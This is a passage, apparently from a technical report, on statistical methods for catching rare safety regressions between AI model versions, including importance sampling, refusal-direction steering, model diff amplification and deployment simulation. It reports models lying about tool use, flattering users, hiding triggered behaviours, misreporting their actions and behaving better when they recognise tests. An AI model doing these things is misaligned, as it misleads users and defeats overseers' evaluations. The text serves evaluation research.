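Suppose the tested model fails once in 10,000 draws, the proposal model fails once in 10, and every failure has the same weight. The weight is then 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and w̄/p is 10. A relative standard error of 20% takes 9/0.04 = 225 draws, of which about 22 are failures, compared with about 250,000 draws for direct sampling. Under the same conditions, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 between versions would take about 280 draws per version instead of 185,000.

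Assuming equal weights is optimistic, because the proposal model makes some failures much more likely and others only slightly more likely. In the table, both failure rates stay the same, but the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution across the proposal model's failures.

| Standard deviation of the log weight | Draws for a 20% standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 225 |
| 1 | about 650 |
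| 2 | about 13,600 |
| 3 | about 2 million |

In the last row, importance sampling needs eight times as many draws as direct sampling. Long outputs make this more likely, because every token contributes to the weight. If each token independently adds a term with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the log weight, the standard deviation of the log weight is 2 after 400 tokens and 3 after 900.

### When the proposal model misses a kind of failure

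Now suppose the tested model fails in two ways, each in 1 of 20,000 conversations. It sometimes says it ran a search when it did not, and it sometimes implies this by citing a source it never opened. The proposal model makes the false statement in 10% of conversations but cites an unopened source in only 1 in 10 million conversations.

Outright claims have a weight of 0.0005 and invented citations have a weight of 500. A run of 225 draws contains about 22 outright claims and almost certainly no invented citations. The resulting estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 20%. An ordinary 95% upper bound would be about 0.66 in 10,000, so the update would appear to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 even though its true rate is slightly above that limit.

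About one run in 44,000 does contain an invented citation, and its estimate is then over 200%, which is impossible for a failure rate. The average over all runs is correct only because of these rare, huge estimates. The true w̄ is about 250, so a real standard error of 20% would take 62 million draws. With 10,000 draws instead of 225, the answer is still wrong but looks more precise, with an apparent error of 3%.

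Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this is a general weakness of estimating the error from the same draws. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the two distributions are, but the true error may need far more draws to fall. They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, since a large share is a warning sign. They also give an example, similar to the invented citations, in which this check fails. Half of the target's probability lies on one outcome that the proposal almost never draws, so all the weights look equal until that outcome turns up.

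Experience from engineering suggests that having several kinds of failure is a serious difficulty. Engineers often centre the proposal distribution on the most probable way for a rare event to happen. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) show that even when one way dominates, the relative error of this standard method grows as the event gets rarer, unless the number of draws grows too. They propose corrections based on the local shape of the region where the event occurs, but warn that the method can have a higher variance than direct sampling if the chosen point is not dominant. A language model can word a false claim in thousands of ways, and there is no obvious reason for one of them to dominate.

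### Why a clean run gives no bound

If 30,000 draws from the proposal model contain no failure, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the proposal model's failure rate. It doesn't bound the tested model's rate, because failures the proposal model didn't produce could have any importance weight. For example, a proposal model that never uses tools might never make a false claim about one, even if the tested model does.

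The developer can fix this by mixing in outputs from the tested model. Before each conversation it tosses a coin, and depending on the result it draws the whole conversation from one model or the other. If a share λ comes from the tested model, the probability of an output under the mixture is

λ × P_test(x) + (1 − λ) × P_prop(x)

The probability of sampling x is at least λ × P_test(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ, which is 2 when λ is one half. In that case, if none of n sampled conversations fails, the upper bound on the tested model's failure rate is about 6/n. If some fail, the developer can keep each failure with probability w/2, where w is its weight, compute the Clopper-Pearson bound for the number kept out of n, and double that bound.

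These bounds are valid, but they require about as many draws from the tested model as direct sampling does. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 60,000 draws from the mixture, about half of them from the tested model. A failure that the proposal model never produces can appear only in that half, so no method of analysis can reduce the number of draws needed without an assumption about what form the failures take.

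The mixture is more useful for estimates. If the proposal model produces every kind of failure equally well, as in the example with equal weights, mixing roughly doubles the number of draws needed, from 225 to about 475. If the proposal model rarely produces invented citations, mixing cuts the number from 62 million to about 250,000, the same as direct sampling. A short run can still mislead, because 225 draws from the mixture have only a 0.6% chance of including an invented citation.

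Mixing the two models at every token, instead of once per conversation, limits the importance weights much less. Each token's ratio is at most 1/λ, where λ is the tested model's share of the mixture, so the weight of a text of T tokens is at most (1/λ)^T. For 200 tokens, this cap is about 10^60 at λ = 0.5 and 1.4 billion at λ = 0.9. It drops to 7.5 at λ = 0.99, but the proposal model then has little influence on the text.

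### Reusing the old version's outputs

The developer in the example already has 300,000 graded conversations from the old version, none of which fails. Treating the old version as a proposal model and reweighting these conversations to represent the new version would avoid sampling the new version at all. However, every term in the estimate would be zero whatever the weights are, so the estimate would be zero even if the new version failed in every conversation.

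Chatterjee and Diaconis give a more general reason to expect trouble. They measure how far apart two distributions are by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the probability ratio over draws from the target distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In many cases the number of draws needed is roughly

e^D

where D is the divergence. Well below this number the estimate is usually too low, and well above it the estimate is usually good. The rule holds when the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average.

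The rule gives about 150 draws for a D of 5 nats and 7 × 10^10 for 25 nats. Divergence adds up over a text, so if an update changes the token probabilities by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the versions are 5 nats apart after 100 tokens and 25 nats apart after 500. Reweighting long conversations would then be impractical even for behaviour that is common in the new version.

For rare events, the relevant divergence is between the tested model's failures and the proposal model's outputs, which equals the average of ln(w/p) over the tested model's failures. A simple example is the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, about 1.5 in 10^17. Tossing a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and reweighting the results gives this chance to within a relative standard error of 20% in about 130 draws. (The preprint by Chatterjee and Diaconis uses the same example, but its figures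 of 10^45 draws for direct sampling and 10^28 for importance sampling are far too high.)

The old version is a poor proposal model when an update has caused a large regression, because it hardly ever produces the new behaviour. Suppose the new version makes a particular false claim once in 10,000 conversations and the old version makes it once in 100 million. The weight is 10,000 and the divergence is 18.4 nats, so the developer would need about 100 million conversations from the old version to expect one example. The 300,000 it has would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

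Outputs from the old version are more useful if some of them are failures. The developer can check whether the new version gives those failures a higher probability than the old version did. This shows whether known failures have become more likely, but not whether the update introduced new ones.

### The first tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early comparison of methods for this problem. The task was to estimate how often a random prompt would lead a model to output one particular next token. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and always output their most probable next token, so the randomness came from the prompts. These were strings of tokens drawn independently from eight distributions, such as random Python code.

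"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods on target tokens that occurred between once in 100,000 prompts and once in a billion. It measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion prompts per model and distribution. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of the targets even once. The importance samplers favoured prompt tokens that raised the model's score for the target. Activation extrapolation instead fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and calculated how often they would land in the region that produces the target, so it didn't need to find an example.

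Importance sampling was more accurate on average than either extrapolation method, but the better of those two still beat direct sampling. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to targets whose true rates they knew. A developer testing a new model couldn't fit this curve because it wouldn't know the true rates, so its estimates would probably be less accurate.

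They also describe a case that importance sampling can't handle. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a code designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of any given code is still easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling needs examples of prompts that produce the code, so it is at least as hard as finding one.

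### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. For each fixed request, they estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer under ordinary random sampling.

The proposal models come from steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. For each model, the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction, with adjustable strength, makes the model refuse less often. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but the answers resemble the original model's less, which makes the importance weights more uneven.

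Two further settings keep the proposal close to the tested model: the share of the tested model mixed in at each token, and the number of tokens after which the tested model takes over completely. After that point, the proposal and the tested model give each token the same probability, so only the earlier tokens affect the weight. If the models contribute equally to each of the first ten tokens and the tested model generates the rest, the weight can't exceed 2^10, or 1,024.

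The ideal proposal model would produce only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal the tested model's rate of harmful answers, p, so a single draw would give p exactly. Building such a model would require already knowing what the method is meant to find out, so Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to search for the closest available settings. They drew answers from proposal models with random settings, weighted the harmful answers to represent the tested model, and chose the settings that gave those answers the highest weighted log probability. They searched on a tenth of the requests, then used the resulting proposal model for all of them. At 500 draws per request, the chosen settings had a smaller error for every model than any of the fixed steering strengths compared. However, the search can't correct for a kind of harm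 that no candidate produces, because such answers never enter the calculation.

On the 313 harmful requests described earlier, estimates from 1,000 steered answers mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. The paper reports that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The paper also tests for flattering agreement with the user and invented facts, using 20 harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

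The check is weak at very low probabilities. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a two-sided 95% interval from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with such an estimate is little evidence of accuracy. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, so among very rare failures it kept only those where direct sampling found one by chance. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their direct estimates are less reliable at very low probabilities.

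Even lower estimates are harder to interpret. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The zero means that no harmful answer with a measurable weight was sampled. Phi-4's estimate may mean only that it would very rarely word a harmful answer the way the steered model did.

Importance sampling is also more sensitive to grader errors than direct sampling. A refusal is more probable under the tested model than under the steered one, so its weight is usually above 1. If the grader wrongly flags one refusal with a weight of 1.5 as a failure in a run of 1,000 samples, the estimated failure rate rises by 0.15 percentage points.

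The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which developers have for their own models but outside testers usually lack. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the estimator to reasoning by including the reasoning text in the weight, and to longer conversations by multiplying the weights of successive turns. The formulas are correct, but a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 2,500 tokens. This means that long agent runs might require far more draws than short answers.

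### How the prompts limit the saving

The reported savings are for one request at a time, but the developer in the example wants the failure rate over all its users' conversations. Making the model less safe doesn't help the developer find rare prompts.

Suppose the developer draws a new prompt from ordinary traffic for each answer and changes only the model. Even with the ideal proposal model for every prompt, w̄ can't be lower than

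p + ρ(1 − p)

which, with ρ as the intra-cluster correlation, is the chance that a prompt that failed once will fail again. The table applies this limit to the three populations of prompts from the discussion of repeated sampling.

| Which prompts fail | Fewest draws for a 20% standard error |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, 1 time in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 prompt in 1,000, 10% of the time | about 25,000 |
| 1 prompt in 10,000, every time | about 250,000 |

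Importance sampling doesn't help in the last row, because the tested model already fails whenever it gets one of the bad prompts and the only difficulty is finding them. The developer could also draw prompts from a distribution in which the bad ones are more common, as Wu and Hilton did, but it would need a good idea of what a bad prompt looks like. Importance sampling therefore works best for failures that many prompts can trigger, each with a low probability.

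### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, avoids importance weights. It creates a series of models between the tested model and a less safe one, measures the failure rate where it is high, and extends the trend to the tested model.

The mixing happens in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. At each token, the intermediate model uses

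α × logits_tested + (1 − α) × logits_unsafe

An α of 0 gives the less safe model and an α of 1 gives the tested one. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate falls linearly as α rises, once the rate is below 50%.

A model that makes a single choice between complying and refusing shows why this extrapolation might work. Suppose the less safe model complies 90% of the time and the tested model once in 10,000. Mixing the two models' scores equally (α = 0.5) gives a compliance rate of 2.9%, and an α of 0.75 gives 0.17%. A line through the logarithms of those two rates reaches about 1 in 10,000 at an α of 1, which matches the tested model's true rate. A real answer involves hundreds of choices, so there the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

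The experiment used Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy with its refusal direction removed. For each harmful request, the procedure started close to the tested model and moved towards the unsafe copy in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers per step, until at least half were harmful. It then moved back towards the tested model, sampling up to 100 answers per step, until a step produced no harmful answers. Finally, it fitted the line.

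The evaluation used requests to which Qwen 3 4B gave no harmful answer in 100 attempts. It tested how well each method separated requests that led to at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that led to none. Logit path extrapolation did this better than importance sampling, and as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers.

The score in this test depends only on how the requests are ranked, so it would be the same if every estimated rate were a hundred times too high. The result supports using the method to decide which requests to examine further, but it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate or provide an upper bound on them. The importance sampling that the method beat was a basic version that drew directly from the unsafe copy, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

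Extrapolation, like importance sampling, can miss failures that don't become more common in the less safe models. Suppose the tested model produces one kind of false claim in 1 of 10,000 conversations and another in 1 of a million, and removing its refusals makes only the rarer kind common. Nearly all the failures in the intermediate models will then be of the rarer kind, so extrapolation will give an estimate of about 1 in a million, a hundred times below the true total. Extrapolation can also magnify chance errors, because the last point on the line may rest on one harmful answer in 100, and the line is then extended by two or more orders of magnitude.

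### Amplifying the difference between versions

A less safe model helps to find harms that the developer already suspects. For a regression, the developer can instead exaggerate whatever the update changed. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, samples each token from

logits_new + β × (logits_new − logits_old)

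where β is positive. Suppose the odds of a token that begins a false claim rise from 1 in a million in the old version to 1 in 10,000 in the new one. With a β of 1, the formula repeats the hundredfold increase, and the odds become 1 in 100. A token that is equally likely in both versions gets no boost relative to others that haven't changed, and one that has become less likely gets rarer still. The method therefore directs the search towards what the update made worse, without needing a definition of the harm.

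Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With amplification at β = 0.3, about 1 in 30 was harmful, and the answers were still coherent. Across training sets with different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common.

Amplification can also give an early warning during training. Before its final stage of training, OLMo 2 1B, another small model, refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After that stage, it complied once in 100 attempts. When only 5% of the stage was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. In another test, a model trained to output a hateful phrase after a secret trigger did so without the trigger once in 5,000 answers. Amplification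 raised this to once in 50. A tester could then notice the phrase without knowing the trigger, though the method depended on the model sometimes producing the phrase without it.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a similar method on 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to admit them. The method also works without the original model, which a tester may no longer have, by comparing the altered model with a copy that has been given a safety prompt.

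Goodfire describes amplification as a way to detect behaviour, not to measure how common it is. A behaviour's frequency in the amplified model depends on the size of the change and on β as well as on the rate in the new version, so it can't be compared with a tolerable rate. For example, suppose a behaviour's odds rise from 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion. With a β of 3, the formula applies that thousandfold increase three more times, and the amplified model shows the behaviour in half of its answers, even though a user of the new version would hardly ever see it.

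The developer can, however, use the amplified model as a proposal model, since the developer has all the probabilities needed to compute the weights. The estimates would have the usual weaknesses of importance sampling, but the proposal model would oversample failures that the update made more likely.

### When the results support a bound, an estimate or a search

Importance sampling can prove an update unsafe much more easily than it can prove one safe. The developer chooses a minimum weight c before sampling, then counts only failures with at least that weight. The tested model's failure rate is at least c times the rate at which the proposal model produces such failures. Any kinds of failure that the proposal model misses can only raise the true rate.

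For example, suppose c is 0.004, and 100 of 1,000 draws are failures with at least that weight. The 95% lower confidence bound on the proposal model's rate of such failures is about 8.4%, so the tested model fails in at least 3.4 of every 10,000 conversations. That is enough to hold back an update if the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 conversations, provided the grader judged those 100 draws correctly.

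| Method | What it can support | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | An upper bound | The draws are independent and come from the tested model |
| Mixture of whole conversations | An upper bound or an estimate | The probabilities under both models are exact |
| Importance sampling from a less safe model | An estimate or a lower bound | For an estimate, the proposal model produces every important kind of failure |
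| Logit path extrapolation | A ranking of prompts or a rough estimate | The trend stays straight all the way to the tested model |
| Amplified difference between versions | Examples of new failures | The update made the behaviour more likely in the outputs sampled |

For the false claims about tools, the developer still has to collect its 29,956 clean conversations with the new version. It would help to sample a few thousand conversations from an amplified model first. If these contain a kind of false claim that the grader doesn't recognise, the developer can correct the grader before collecting the larger sample.

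## Why rare regressions get through pre-release comparison

A developer can collect enough conversations, analyse them correctly and still release an update with a regression. The test may use prompts unlike real ones, or run the model in an environment that differs from the product. There may be no grader for the behaviour, or changes in opposite directions may cancel out in an average. The model may behave better because it recognises the test. Sometimes testers notice a problem and the developer releases the update anyway. More samples of the same kind help only if the test had too few, and otherwise make the developer more confident of a wrong answer.

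### Regressions too rare for the sample

If an update fails in 1 in a million conversations, a sample of 30,000 has a 97% chance of containing no failures, and no analysis of the outputs alone can make up for their absence. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI replays real conversations with a new model, but does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

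In the accounts discussed below, no developer blames a missed regression on too few draws. The problem may still be common, because a regression too rare to appear in a test is also hard to notice in use and hard to trace to an update, which makes it less likely to be documented.

### Behaviour that nobody measured

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives no failure rate, but the behaviour was common enough for the company to notice within two days of completing the release. If 1 in 20 replies had been clearly sycophantic, a sample of 100 graded replies would have had a 99% chance of containing at least one.

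OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the developer compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. One change in the update was a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly measured what the training had already optimised. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

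Some expert testers did say the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Kaur's method of comparing evidence, described earlier, shows why the testers' doubts could deserve more weight. In an invented example, users approve of 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones, while experts feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones. The users' approval then slightly raises the odds that an update is sycophantic, and the experts' unease triples them. If bad updates pass a test as often as good ones, a pass provides no reassurance, however large the sample.

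Calculator hacking, in which the model does sums in the browser tool while appearing to search, also reached users because nobody was tracking it. It appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Williams and colleagues plot its rate in GPT-5.1 without stating the number, but report 11.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. At the GPT-5.4 rate, a sample of about 8,500 replies has a 95% chance of containing an example. A large comparison uses far more replies than that, but the developer still needs a person or program to recognise the behaviour.

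A harmless quirk in the same models shows how much detecting a change can depend on luck. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It gives no absolute rate, so the sample size needed to detect the rise is unknown. If the old rate was 1 in 10,000 replies, a comparison with 80% power would have needed about 76,000 replies per version. If it was 1 in a million, it would have needed about 7.6 million.

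### Prompts and servers unlike those in use

Mentions of goblins were also concentrated in one setting. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest. A test that used only the default personality would have found about a third of the average rate.

Test sets built from past failures also leave out conversations that the old version handled well. OpenAI says it built its challenging prompts around cases that its models did not yet handle well, so repeating them thousands of times will not sample those conversations.

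Even with the right prompts, the test can miss a fault that depends on the surrounding software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. These faults made replies worse although Anthropic had not released a new model. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and it affected 16% in the worst hour.

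The other two faults began in late August. The first occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The second sometimes excluded the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. A test with a different batch size might never trigger it, however many samples it drew.

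Anthropic used benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It published the share of requests sent to the wrong servers, but not how many replies were worse as a result.

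Suppose a model's accuracy on a benchmark fell from 50% to 40% on misrouted requests. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, average accuracy would fall by 0.08 percentage points. A test on the production servers would need about 4.8 million questions per version to detect that drop with 80% power, or about 12,000 if 16% of requests were misrouted. A test on servers that routed every request correctly would miss the fault no matter how many questions it used. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

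The harm was also spread unevenly, which the average did not show. If a user's request went to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too, so some users got many poor replies and others got none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

### Opposite changes and a regression caught in time

An average can also stay level because one behaviour improves while another gets worse. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 turns, while calculator hacking rose from 11.0 to 35.2. A test that counted both as badly handled tasks would have recorded a slight improvement, from 56.0 before the update to 52.8 after. A larger sample would have confirmed that improvement, because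 the total did fall.

OpenAI found changes of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but worse at asking permission and explaining what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, says internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, including inaccurate accounts of its actions. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release, which it had planned for October.

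Measuring these behaviours separately probably helped, since an overall task-completion score could have gone up despite the regression. Neither report gives a failure rate, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI can catch rare regressions or only fairly common ones. OpenAI still has to find out what caused the change.

Developers sometimes release a model despite finding a regression. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of two later models, which were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to manipulate into answering forbidden requests. It adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests and released both models.

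### Replaying real conversations with the new model

Williams and colleagues developed deployment simulation to make tests more like real use. The new model writes the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, each cut off at a randomly chosen user message. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic to check the forecasts.

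The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. It covered 20 categories, of which 11 concern harmful content and most of the others concern misleading the user. It used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

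For GPT-5.4, they registered three hypotheses in advance:

- The simulation would forecast failure rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.
- It would forecast them better than results on the challenging prompts.
- GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

The first two hypotheses needed a score for each forecast. For a forecast rate p, and K failures in N real replies, the score is

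−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising.

The simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. They scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
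|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Common behaviours dominate this average. The error on fabricated facts affected it so much that the simulation would have had the better average score without that category. The first hypothesis is therefore a poor guide to how well the method forecasts rare harms. The forecast for calculator hacking suggested that the behaviour would become about six times less common than in GPT-5.2, but it became three times more common. In 200,000 replies, the forecast rate corresponds to about three cases and the observed rate to about 70. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so a bigger simulation would not have fixed it.

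The evidence for the second hypothesis is stronger, but the researchers don't treat it as confirmation. The simulation beat the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories where both gave a forecast, with a p-value of 4.7%. The researchers had revised the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, and they corrected errors after looking. One of those errors, a wrong GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, had made the simulation look better against the no-change forecast. The p-value was 13% with the original forecasts, which they registered before the release.

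The simulation was more successful at forecasting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts for seven. The simulation was right in every case where the challenging prompts were, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 3.1%. However, three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they produced no failures in either version. Without these three, the simulation was right for nine of ten changes and the challenging prompts for seven, a difference that could easily be luck. Only four of the 13 forecasts were for GPT-5.4, and the researchers made the other nine after the models were already in use.

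They also report that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first result favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those categories. Before a release, the developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, collected after the release, found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. This supports the third hypothesis if the audit detects every behaviour with ten or more examples, as the researchers assumed. With the same assumptions, a simulation of 200,000 replies before release could only rule out new behaviours that occur in at least 1 in 10,000 replies.

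### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model for different things, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Only the environment then differs from real use, so any difference in the failure rate beyond chance comes from the simulation. The total error is the product of two ratios:

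forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate in own replay) × (rate in own replay / real rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

Differences between the test environment and the product caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, so these differences must account for at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they sampled replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they say they have since fixed.

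Replaying old conversations is harder when a model uses tools, because a web page or file may have changed in the meantime. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had access to the original run, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A GPT-5.4-based judge compared real and simulated runs. It labelled the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against versions of this judge, so a different judge might be better at telling the runs apart.

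In the typical category, failure rates varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. A developer who compares last month's rates with this month's could therefore mistake ordinary variation for a regression.

According to OpenAI, the median forecast across the GPT-5 models was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the largest errors could be about ten times greater. A developer who uses replayed conversations needs to allow for such errors. In the invented example, 29,956 clean replays would show that the rate of false claims in the simulation is below 1 in 10,000. If the rate in real use could be twice the simulated rate, the developer would need about 60,000 clean replays, and allowing for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would take more than 600,000.

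### Models that recognise a test

A regression can look like an improvement if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose the old version fails in 2 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations and the new version in 4. Neither fails when it recognises a test, but the old version recognises tests half the time and the new version 90% of the time. The measured failure rate will then be 1 per 10,000 for the old version and 0.4 per 10,000 for the new one, although the real rate has doubled.

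*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The version published by OpenAI cites Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 as examples. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of testing as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

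Williams and colleagues compared real traffic, simulated traffic and conventional tests of GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

| Share of samples | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
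|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | about 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% | 0.8% to 29% |

The simulated conversations were much closer to real use on every measure. But the first row shows only that GPT-5.2 could recognise conventional tests when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, not that it was thinking about being tested while it answered. The highest figure in the second row comes almost entirely from one group of tasks, about sabotaging safety evaluations, where 44% of samples mentioned testing. Ten of the other 14 groups in that collection had rates below 1%.

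A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of stated awareness doesn't rule out recognition. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% from an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint, but this drop doesn't prove that recognition became less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider that result alongside the findings on test awareness.

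### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't replay a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

The researchers replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations for each model. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models had the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Calculator hacking also appeared in the GPT-5.1 replays at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the original conversations came from models without this behaviour.

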